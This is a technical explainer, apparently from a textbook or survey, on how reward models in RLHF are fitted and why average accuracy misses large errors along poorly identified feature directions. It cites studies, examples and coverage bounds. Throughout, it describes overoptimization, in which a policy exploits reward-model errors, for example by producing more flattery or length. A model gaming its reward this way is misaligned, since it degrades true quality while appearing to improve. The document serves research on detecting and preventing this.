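# Error in Learned Reward Models Along Poorly Identified Directions

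## How a reward model is fitted and which directions its data pins down

A reward model is a statistical model that scores the responses an AI system might produce. Developers use it to train the system in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the standard form of RLHF to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI built in 2022. Developers first train a language model to answer questions by showing it good answers. They then collect human judgments of which of two responses is better and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, they have the language model write many responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The language model adjusted in this last step is called the policy.

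Comparisons suit qualities such as tone or tact, where nobody can specify a single correct answer. Automatic checkers now do much of the scoring in mathematics and programming, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such checks capture only a narrow notion of quality. Developers still depend on a reward model to score other aspects of quality. The model is estimated from a finite sample of judgments, which determines some parts of it far more precisely than others.

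### From comparisons to a score

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), illustrates the data used to fit a reward model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy. Some teams collect finer judgments, such as ratings on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that they still reduce these to a preferred and a rejected response before training. AI models now also supply many of these labels, although the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

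To turn wins and losses into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a person preferring response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. In its basic form, the model treats all labelers as if they shared one scale of quality, which they do not.

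The scores come from a modified language model. Developers remove its last layer, which would normally predict the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Everything before that layer then works as a feature extractor. It converts a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, the feature vector φ. Liu and colleagues list some typical lengths: 4,096 numbers for the open model LLaMA 7B, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The new last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is r = θ·φ, where θ is the list of weights. For two responses to the same prompt this gives

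r_a − r_b = θ·φ_a − θ·φ_b = θ·z, with z = φ_a − φ_b.

The vector z is the feature difference, and the Bradley-Terry probability becomes σ(θ·z). This is logistic regression with feature differences as the inputs. Fitting the model means choosing the θ that makes the labelers' choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log σ(θ·z) over all pairs, where z is the winner's features minus the loser's. Each pair's term is close to zero when the winner scores much higher and large when the loser does. Most teams go through the data only once, because further passes tend to make the model memorize its training pairs.

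### From a score to a policy

Once the reward model is fitted, the policy writes responses to prompts and the reward model scores each one. A reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of the responses that scored well. When training InstructGPT, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from each score for drifting from the model's behavior before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use the same scores. It leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

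The penalty is meant to limit overoptimization, in which further training raises a policy's learned reward but lowers its true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in an artificial setting where they could compute the true quality. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human labelers, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from its choices. As responses were optimized against the learned scores, the stand-in's score first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later proved in a simplified model that the amount of data limits the achievable gain, which grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, however far the policy moves from its starting point. A good average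 score on held-out comparisons does not prevent overoptimization, because optimization favors the responses that the reward model rates too highly.

### How much information a comparison carries

How precisely do the comparisons fix θ? The answer comes from asking how fast the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. Take a single comparison with feature difference z. Write p for σ(θ·z), and let h be 1 if response a won and 0 if it lost. The log-probability of the observed label is

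ℓ(θ) = h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p).

The slope of σ at any point is p(1 − p). Differentiating ℓ once with respect to θ therefore gives (h − p)z, and differentiating again gives −p(1 − p) z zᵀ. Here z zᵀ is a square table of numbers whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the j-th and k-th entries of z. The second derivative measures curvature. If ℓ has a sharp peak, only a narrow range of θ explains the labels well, while a flat top leaves many values almost equally good. Reversing the sign and adding up all the comparisons gives the information matrix:

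I = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this matrix for the last layer of a reward model and cite the standard result that its inverse approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. The covariance describes how large the errors in the weights tend to be and how they vary together. The argument for this result has four steps.

1. At the fitted value θ̂ the slopes of all the comparisons cancel, so Σ (h − p̂)z = 0, where p̂ is the fitted probability.
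2. If θ̂ is close to the true value θ*, then p̂ is approximately p + p(1 − p) z·(θ̂ − θ*), with p now the true probability. Putting this into the first equation gives I(θ̂ − θ*) ≈ Σ (h − p)z.
3. The right-hand side is pure labeling noise. Each h − p averages zero and has variance p(1 − p), like the toss of a biased coin. If the labels are independent, the covariance of the whole sum is Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ, which is I again.
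4. Solving for the error means multiplying by I⁻¹, which enters the covariance twice. The covariance of θ̂ is therefore about I⁻¹ I I⁻¹ = I⁻¹.

So the same matrix describes both the curvature and the noise, and one copy cancels. This requires a correct Bradley-Terry model, many more comparisons than weights, and independent labels. The last condition often fails. For example, the 36 pairs from one ranking of nine responses come from a single judgment, and OpenAI found them so strongly correlated that shuffling them together as separate examples made the reward model overfit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive the covariance for rankings split into pairs, where the cancellation in the fourth step no longer happens. Treating such pairs as independent usually makes the weights seem more precise than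 they are. Because p depends on the unknown true θ, users of the formula insert the fitted probabilities instead.

A direction is a weighted combination of the parameters, which one can write as a vector v of length 1. The information that the data carries about it is

vᵀ I v = Σ p(1 − p)(v·z)².

The information each comparison contributes along v is the product of (v·z)² and p(1 − p). The first factor is small when the two responses have similar features along v. Because it is squared, a pair that differs a tenth as much carries a hundredth of the information. The second factor is small when one response is almost certain to win. It is largest, at 0.25, when both are equally likely to win, and drops to 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time and to about 0.01 at 99%, one twenty-fifth of the maximum. Shen and colleagues compare such a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and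 a beginner, which reveals little about the strength of either.

It is hard to make both factors large at once, because responses with very different features often differ widely in quality too. The most useful pairs usually have very different features but leave people nearly undecided. However, learning how strongly people care about quality differences along θ itself requires pairs with such a difference. The product of the two factors is then largest at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

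### Well identified, poorly identified and unidentified directions

The eigenvectors of the information matrix reduce the infinitely many directions to a manageable list. They can always be chosen to be mutually perpendicular, with uncorrelated estimation errors along different ones. Each has an eigenvalue λ, which is the amount of information in that direction. The variance of the estimate along it is 1/λ, and the standard error is 1/√λ. The plausible values of θ can be pictured as an ellipsoid centered on θ̂, with the eigenvectors as its axes. The ellipsoid is longest in the direction where λ is smallest.

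The eigenvalues can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose one feature measures how thorough a response is and another measures how much it flatters the user. Labelers judge 10,000 pairs of responses, all written by the same model. The two responses in a pair typically differ by 1 unit in thoroughness but only by 0.05 in flattery, because the model rarely flatters. These two differences are unrelated, and p(1 − p) is about 0.2 for every pair. A third feature records the language of the prompt, so it has the same value for both responses in a pair.

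| Direction | Information λ | Standard error of the weight | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 10,000 × 0.2 × 1² = 2,000 | 0.02 | Well identified |
| Flattery | 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.05² = 5 | 0.45 | Poorly identified |
| Language of the prompt | 0 | No limit | Unidentified |

On pairs like those in the data, the uncertainty about flattery shifts the predicted reward gap by only about 0.05 × 0.45, or 0.02. If a policy produces a response 3 units more flattering than its rival, the standard error of the gap rises to 1.3, enough to turn an even match into a predicted win rate of 79%. Whether a poorly identified direction does harm thus depends on how far the policy's responses vary along it, which is the question of coverage. Eigenvalues also depend on the units of the features. Measuring flattery in units ten times as large divides every difference in flattery by ten and lowers the eigenvalue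 from 5 to 0.05, without adding or removing any information.

In practice, eigenvectors seldom correspond to a single nameable property. For example, if thorough responses are nearly always long, the comparisons determine the combined weight on thoroughness and length but barely constrain how that weight divides between the two. The poorly identified direction then adds weight to length and removes it from thoroughness.

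Along an unidentified direction, unlike a poorly identified one, more comparisons of the same kind add no information. Under plain gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of fitting, each comparison moves θ by a multiple of its z. If every z is zero along some direction, the weight there keeps its starting value, which is often random. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error of the fitted θ shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons, but they measure the error in a norm that weights each direction by how much the feature differences vary along it. An unidentified direction gets zero weight in that norm, so the guarantee places no limit on the error there.

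The standard example of an unidentified direction is a constant added to every reward. It leaves the reward gap between any two responses to the same prompt unchanged, and so leaves the preference probabilities unchanged too. The same is true of an offset that depends only on the prompt. Such offsets are harmless to a policy choosing among responses to a given prompt, because they cannot change its choice. Practitioners fix the zero point by convention. OpenAI shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, and Shen and colleagues leave the constant term out of the last layer. The offset does matter when comparing scores across prompts or discarding every response below a fixed score. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly warns that a reward model is not "an absolute measurement device".

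Other unidentified directions can cause errors. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The feature difference is (0, 1), up to its sign, so the comparisons carry no information about the first weight. As long as every response has a 1 in first place, that weight adds the same constant to every score. But if a policy finds a response with a 3 there, that response's score depends on a weight the comparisons did not determine. Missing comparisons between items can have the same effect. The appendix to *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that, for a fixed set of items, the scores are identifiable up to a constant only if chains of comparisons connect all the items. If labelers compare terse responses only with terse ones and long responses only with long ones, and the features do not link the two groups, the data does not determine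 the difference in scores between the groups.

Labelers' inattention can also make the reward harder to identify. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who pay only partial attention, so their choices depend on the reward gap multiplied by an attention factor below 1. If the factor is unknown, the labels determine only the product, so a small gap judged attentively can't be distinguished from a large one judged carelessly. Even if the factor is known, the maximum information per label is proportional to the square of the factor, so halving attention means about four times as many labels are needed for the same precision.

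### What the fixed-feature simplification leaves out

The analysis so far treats the features as given and only the last layer's weights as unknown, but real training also changes the feature extractor. Zhu and colleagues say in a footnote that they hold the features fixed to keep the theory simple and that InstructGPT did not. Shen and colleagues compute the information matrix from the current last-layer features, use it to pick comparisons, and then retrain all the layers of their reward model, a small network on top of embeddings from existing language models. The method worked well in their tests. They conjecture that such embeddings are already close to features on which reward depends linearly, and they list the need for informative features as a limitation.

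The approximation can be extended to all of a network's parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) replaces the feature difference with a difference of gradients, which measure how much each response's score would change if each parameter moved slightly. The factor p(1 − p) stays, so comparisons with near-certain outcomes still contribute almost nothing. But the resulting matrix is very large, and a set of n comparisons can inform at most n independent directions. With billions of parameters and a few hundred thousand comparisons, almost all directions are unidentified, though most of them may have no effect on any score that matters. Using only the last layer gives a matrix small enough to compute and inspect.

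Considering only the last layer ignores uncertainty about the features themselves. A different feature extractor might have explained the same comparisons equally well and scored new responses differently. Within the same approximation, treating more parameters as unknown can never lower the variance of a predicted reward gap, so the last-layer standard error is best read as a lower bound. A more serious problem is that the last-layer analysis misses properties that the features don't capture. If the extractor gives a correct proof and a subtly broken one the same feature vector, then z is zero and the reward model cannot tell them apart. The last-layer matrix has no direction for this distinction, so its eigenvalues can all be well above zero despite the problem.

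## What average error scores measure and what they leave out

Developers usually judge a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. They count how often the model gives the higher score to the response people chose, or compute some other average over the held-out pairs. These pairs normally come from the same source as the training data, so the two responses in a pair hardly differ along the directions that the training data poorly identifies. Errors in those directions barely move the average, even when they are large.

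### Why poor identification cancels out of the average

When all the labels are near ties, the cancellation is exact. Write Σ for the average of z zᵀ over the n training comparisons, which records how much the feature differences vary in each direction. Near ties have p(1 − p) close to 1/4, so the information matrix is I = (n/4)Σ and the covariance of the fitted weights is about I⁻¹ = (4/n)Σ⁻¹. On a new pair with feature difference z, the error in the predicted reward gap is z·(θ̂ − θ*). Its expected square is

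zᵀ I⁻¹ z = (4/n) zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z.

If the new pairs resemble the training pairs, the average of zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z over them is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ. This product is the d × d identity matrix, so its trace is d. The mean squared error in reward gaps is therefore 4d/n.

Suppose the feature differences have mean square s along some eigenvector. The weight estimated along it has variance 4/(ns), and a test pair multiplies the error in that weight by a difference whose mean square is s, so the factors of s cancel and leave 4/n. Every direction where s is above zero therefore adds the same amount to the test error, however poorly the data identifies it. A direction where s is zero is unidentified and adds nothing.

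Take two features, with feature differences of variance 1 along the first and 0.0001 along the second. Two responses then typically differ by 1 unit in the first feature and by 0.01 in the second. Labelers judge 10,000 near-tied pairs. The information is 10,000 × 0.25 × 1 = 2,500 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second, so the standard errors are 0.02 and 2. The mean squared error on similar pairs is only 4 × 2/10,000 = 0.0008, half of it from each feature. That is a typical error of 0.03 in the reward gap, which moves a predicted win rate by less than one percentage point. But for a pair one unit apart in the second feature, the standard error of the gap is 2, enough to turn an even match into a predicted win rate of 88%. (How far "one unit" really is depends on the scale chosen for the feature, and 10,000 more pairs of the same kind would only bring the 2 down to 1.4.)

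The usual scores would not show this. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 and 1, and each estimate is off by one standard error, giving 0.52 and −1. The fitted model gives the second feature's weight the wrong sign. If the feature differences are normally distributed, the scores are as follows.

| Score | True weights (0.5, 1) | Fitted weights (0.52, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar pairs | 60% | 60% (lower by less than 0.01 points) |
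| Log loss on similar pairs | 0.66 | 0.66 (higher by about 0.0001) |
| Mean squared error in reward gap, similar pairs | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Predicted win rate of a response 1 unit higher on the second feature, otherwise equal | 73% | 27% |

A larger test set is not a practical remedy. Even an evaluator who had the true weights and scored both models on the same fresh pairs would need about 80,000 pairs for the difference in log loss to reach two standard errors. A penalty on large weights, a common safeguard, doesn't solve the problem either. It pulls a poorly identified weight toward zero, which leaves an error about as large as the true weight, and that error counts just as little in the average score on similar test pairs.

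### What the convergence guarantee covers

The guarantee that the error of the fitted weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) has the same blind spot. In full, Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights satisfy

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

In this formula, I is the identity matrix, not the information matrix, and ‖v‖_M means √(vᵀMv). C is a fixed constant, B is the maximum length of θ, and λ is any positive number. The constant γ is the value of p(1 − p) at a reward gap of LB, where L is the maximum length of a feature vector. Because γ can be very small (about 0.007 when LB is 5), the lemma is more useful for showing how fast the error falls than for calculating a specific value.

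If we ignore λ, the square of the norm on the left is (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*), which is the squared error in the reward gap averaged over the training pairs. The lemma therefore bounds an average error. In the two-feature example, this norm is about 0.03, while the ordinary length of the error vector is about 2.

The lemma implies a bound on the error in a single direction, but that bound may be useless. If R is the right-hand side of the lemma, the error along an eigenvector of Σ with mean square difference s is at most R/√(s + λ). When s is large, this bound shrinks as n grows. When s is zero, λ keeps the bound finite at R/√λ, but R is at least C√λ·B, so the bound never falls below CB, however many comparisons the data contains. Since CB is a fixed multiple of B, the limit on θ assumed before seeing the data, λ adds no knowledge about the direction.

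The gap between the two kinds of error affects how well a policy performs. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which a policy that always chooses the response with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, for every n above 1.

### Accuracy, log loss, calibration and benchmark averages

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that exaggerates some gaps tenfold can be as accurate as one that gets them right. An error lowers accuracy only when it reverses a pair, and small errors mainly reverse pairs that people also find hard to separate. Label noise also limits how high accuracy can go. When labelers agree with one another about 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, much of the shortfall from 100% comes from their disagreement rather than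 from errors in the reward model.

Log loss, the quantity that fitting minimizes, does depend on the size of the gaps, but it weights directions much as mean squared error does. A small error e in the gap adds about ½p(1 − p)e² to the expected log loss, and p(1 − p) is also the factor that weights each pair in the information matrix. The cancellation therefore holds even when the pairs are not near ties. The total excess loss is d/(2n), or 1/(2n) per direction.

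Calibration measures whether responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. The usual metric, expected calibration error, is the average difference between predicted and observed win rates across bins of predictions with similar confidence. Errors can cancel within a bin, so a model may overrate flattering responses and underrate blunt ones but still be right on average among its 70% predictions. A model that gives every pair a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if the two responses appear in random order, but it is useless for training.

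Public benchmarks improve somewhat on held-out data because their builders choose what to test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most of them, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. One reward model built on Gemma 2 27B averaged 76.7, with over 95 on safety and on staying on topic, but only 37.2 on following precise instructions such as avoiding a given letter. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar average, 77.7, but scored 57.5 on the same instructions, a difference that a developer comparing only the averages would miss.

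An average score can also barely change while the scores that make it up change substantially. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models with different strengths of a penalty that keeps the rewards in each training batch centered on zero. The models' overall scores on the RM-Bench benchmark stayed between 69.9 and 70.2. As the penalty grew, accuracy on the hard pairs, which differ only subtly, rose from 47.8 to 55.7, while accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4 to 81.9.

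Reporting the domains separately helps, but each domain score is itself an average over many directions, and a benchmark includes only the domains its builders thought of. One domain of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues measures the size of the gaps between scores. Its questions, such as naming a color of the rainbow, have many equally good answers, and a model gets credit when the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A reward model with an arbitrary preference for "green" over "red" can lose points there, even though that preference would not affect its ordinary accuracy.

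### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

What average error scores leave out would matter little if the more accurate reward model reliably produced the better policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) was an early systematic test of whether it does. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same kind of data, randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the "golden" model, whose scores counted as true quality, while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which made 90 pairs. The researchers then optimized a Llama 3 policy against each model, using best-of-n sampling and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO with no KL penalty. To measure regret, the quality lost by optimizing against the copy instead of the golden model, they divided the golden reward gained by optimizing against the copy by the golden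 reward gained by optimizing against the golden model.

Accuracy and policy quality rose together. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. But policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could differ considerably in regret. Calibration correlated much more weakly with policy quality, at 0.173 for best-of-n and 0.063 for PPO. Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation for accuracy, from 0.635 to 0.656 under best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 under PPO. The most informative test pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO, which pushes the policy further.

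Wen and colleagues also worked out that if a learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would exactly determine the degree of overoptimization. Their experiments didn't fit this prediction. With one golden judge, true quality hardly fell as optimization continued, while with another it fell for nearly all the copies, even though the copies had similar accuracy in both cases. Poor identification is one way the assumption can fail. An error in a single weight isn't independent noise, because it affects every response that has the feature, and a policy can exploit it by producing more of that feature. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since its reward models differed in label noise rather than in which responses their data covered. Judge and copy also shared a base model, so they probably overlooked many of the same features, which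 if anything should make accuracy look more predictive than it is in practice.

How well a benchmark score predicts later results depends heavily on how hard the policy optimizes. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models and used each to pick the best of 16 responses on seven tasks. Benchmark score and task performance had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. They then trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. Scores below a certain level were a rough sign of a worse policy, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Some of the top-scoring reward models led to clearly worse ones. This happened when the reward model started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy did (Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of Tulu 3, which share a base model), or when it was trained on a different set of prompts than the policy.

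The contrast makes sense if the reward model's errors lie on responses outside its comparison data. Picking the best of 16 responses can only return a response the starting model wrote, and its KL divergence from that model is at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. PPO can move much further from the starting model and produce responses unlike any in the comparisons. The result on mismatched starting models fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the mismatch may cause other training difficulties.

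The newest test is less favorable to accuracy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against each of 13 reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. They tried ordinary accuracy and three variants of it. No variant had a correlation above 0.4 with the policy's true improvement, and for some language models the correlation was negative. Accuracy on the RewardBench 2 data predicted policy quality much less well than accuracy on the prompts that the policy trained on.

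Shang and colleagues also explain why counting errors may be the wrong approach. In a simplified setting with a single prompt, they prove that some errors do no harm. If a bad response is scored too high but still below the policy's current average, training will generally not favor it. Other errors help, because scoring a mediocre response too low can stop the policy from settling on it before it finds a better one. The researchers therefore stopped counting a wrong ranking as an error when all the rejected responses scored below the policy's average. The correlations improved in most cases but remained weak.

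They prove that if the learned reward is wrong only about responses that the starting policy almost never produces, training on it gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. This is only partly reassuring about poorly identified directions. For the result to hold, the highest starting probability those responses can have shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so it protects a short run much better than a long one. It also assumes that the errors stay confined to rare responses, whereas an error in a feature's weight affects common responses too, in proportion to how much of the feature they have.

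Accuracy may also mislead because a reward model can choose the right response for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly prefers a comforting reply to a clinical one, but cites the comforting reply's bullet points as the reason. The paper studied generative reward models, which write out a justification before choosing. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same policy, the learned reward rose steadily in both cases, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a justification that missed the real reason, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

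As with thoroughness and length, the labels cannot separate comfort from bullet points if the two usually occur together. The difference shows up only when a policy produces bullet points without comfort. Across the models that Lai and colleagues compared, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy, while a score that also required a sound justification had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. The higher figures deserve some caution because they come from a handful of reward models, several of which the researchers had trained to justify their choices well. In addition, a single AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference justifications and graded the answers against them.

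*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) gives some evidence that accuracy predicts policy performance better when the benchmark tests the relevant skill, in this case cultural knowledge. Across policies trained on 17 reward models, accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in performance, while accuracy on a cultural knowledge benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) offers weaker support. Its benchmark for individual preferences predicted performance better than two alternatives, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Those coefficients are what a comparison of only six reward models would give, which is too few to distinguish either value from zero.

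### Low reward variance is a different defect

A reward model can fail as a training signal even if it ranks every response correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low reward variance, meaning that the model's scores vary little across the responses the policy is likely to produce for a prompt. The policy then gets almost no signal about which responses to favor. The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, however accurate the model is.

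One experiment tested whether a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. It used ArmoRM as the true reward and made a second model by compressing the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. This model had perfect accuracy, but its reward variance was only 0.11 once all the reward models were on a common scale. Five learned reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly under the perfectly accurate model than under less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with the average of the two. The negative correlation with accuracy is partly due to the design, which deliberately included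 a perfectly accurate model that was bound to train the policy slowly.

Low reward variance and poor identification are different problems, though both can spoil a policy while accuracy looks fine. Reward variance measures how much the scores of a policy's responses differ, regardless of how well the data supports those scores, which is the question of identification. Even if θ were known exactly, a policy's responses could all score about the same. Conversely, a large random error in a poorly identified weight raises reward variance if the policy's responses vary along that direction. The policy then learns quickly, but it may learn the wrong thing. Razin and colleagues saw something similar with RM-Gemma-2B, a public reward model. It had the highest reward variance for every policy they tried and produced the largest gains in learned reward, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce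 larger gains in true reward.

Low reward variance slows training, so a developer sees the learned reward barely rise. But when error in a poorly identified direction causes overoptimization, the learned reward rises steadily, and the developer gets no such warning. Accuracy matters more in best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

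### Unseen prompts and unseen kinds of response

If the test pairs come from a different source, and their average of z zᵀ is Σ_test instead of Σ, the mean squared error becomes (4/n) times the trace of Σ_test Σ⁻¹, and the two matrices no longer cancel. Suppose the test pairs in the two-feature example typically differed by 0.1 in the second feature instead of 0.01. That feature's share of the error would rise a hundredfold, from 0.0004 to 0.04. Large errors along a poorly identified direction therefore show up in the average only if the new test pairs vary more in that direction than the training pairs did.

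Hong and colleagues tested how well reward models handle new prompts and responses from new language models. Their training set had 51,200 comparisons of responses from 17 language models, with ArmoRM again as the judge. Their four test sets paired either familiar or new prompts with responses from either the same 17 models or four new ones. They scored all but the set with familiar prompts and familiar models using Kendall's τ, the share of response pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For one standard Bradley-Terry reward model, τ was 0.705 on new prompts with familiar response models and 0.587 when the response models were also new. This is equivalent to accuracy falling from about 85% to 79%. A developer who holds out prompts but draws all responses from the same models would miss this drop.

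To look for signs of this in the features, the same team computed their effective rank, roughly the number of directions across which a set of feature vectors spreads. For a standard reward model trained on a different, high-quality dataset, it was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench. The benchmark's responses therefore varied along directions in which the training responses hardly varied, and one would expect such directions to be poorly identified. This evidence is only suggestive, because effective rank describes the features of single responses, not the differences between compared ones, and it ignores how informative each label was. With the centering penalty, the two effective ranks were almost equal, at 33.5 and 33.6.

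A policy produces new responses as it trains, and a reward model may rank these less accurately than the responses in a standard dataset. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model on none of their policy's own responses. It ranked 76% of pairs correctly on a standard dataset but only 59% of the pairs the policy had written. A model trained entirely on the policy's responses ranked 63% correctly on the standard dataset and 66% on the policy's pairs. Wen and colleagues found that testing on the starting policy's responses did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor of regret. The correlation was slightly higher than with the original benchmark responses for PPO, but lower for best-of-n. The starting policy's responses come from the beginning of training, and the damaging errors may lie along directions in which the policy moves only later.

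## Which poorly identified directions a policy will exploit

Ranking directions by their eigenvalues in the information matrix, with the smallest as the most dangerous, has two problems. First, eigenvalues depend on the units of the features. In the two-feature example, measuring the second feature in units a hundred times smaller raises its eigenvalue from 0.25 to 2,500, the same as the first feature's. No direction then looks poorly identified, although the data and every prediction stay the same. Second, the direction with the smallest eigenvalue may be one that no response uses. A feature extractor with thousands of outputs can have many such directions, and errors along them have no effect.

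### Comparing the policy's responses with the data

Both objections disappear if one compares how much the policy's responses vary along a direction with how much the data varied there. Write Σ_data for the average of z zᵀ over the training comparisons and Σ_policy for the same average over pairs that include the policy's responses. For a direction v, the comparison is the ratio

vᵀ Σ_policy v / vᵀ Σ_data v.

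A change of units affects the numerator and denominator equally, so the largest ratio over all directions stays the same. A direction is excluded if neither the policy's responses nor those in the data vary along it. If the policy's responses vary along a direction but those in the data do not, the ratio is infinite.

In research on learning from a fixed dataset, this largest ratio is called the relative condition number. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, contrast it with older guarantees that require full coverage, meaning data that informs every direction or every possible policy. A finite ratio requires only that the data vary wherever the responses of one good policy do. Their matrices contain the features of single choices because their learner observes outcomes directly, whereas with comparisons the matrices contain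 feature differences. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) makes the same point against bounds based on the smallest eigenvalue, which require more data even when the poorly covered direction is irrelevant to the policy.

As with test pairs from a new source, the expected squared error for near-tied labels is (4/n) times the trace of Σ_policy Σ_data⁻¹. If C is the largest ratio of policy variance to data variance along any direction, and d is the number of features, this error lies between 4C/n and 4dC/n. The following values are for the two-feature example with 10,000 comparisons, assuming the policy's responses vary as much in the first feature as the data did.

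| Policy's typical difference in the second feature | Largest ratio | Expected squared error | Typical error in a reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, as in the data | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 4 | 2 |

Fitting the reward model to the same comparisons with a different method is unlikely to help much. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that if the model is correctly specified, ordinary maximum likelihood matches the best worst-case performance of any estimator on the new distribution. A developer therefore has to change the data or restrict the policy.

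### Measuring from a reference response

Each pair in Σ_policy should combine a response from the trained policy with a reference response to the same prompt, such as one from the starting policy. If training makes every response 3 units more flattering, two responses from the trained policy differ no more in flattery than before, so the shift doesn't appear in pairs drawn only from that policy.

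Zhu and colleagues build a reference into their own measure of coverage. Let m be the average feature vector of the best policy's responses minus a fixed reference vector. Their Theorem 3.2 states that, with high probability,

loss in true reward ≤ R · √( mᵀ (Σ_data + λI)⁻¹ m ),

where R is the bound on the weight error from their Lemma 3.1 and I is again the identity matrix. The square root is the coverage term. In the two-feature example, with λ close to zero, it is 1 for a policy whose average response lies one unit from the reference along the first feature, and 100 for one unit along the second. Matching the first guarantee in the second case would take about 10,000 times as many comparisons. The theorem applies to a policy trained with pessimism, and for that reason it needs coverage only of a good policy and not of every policy that training might reach.

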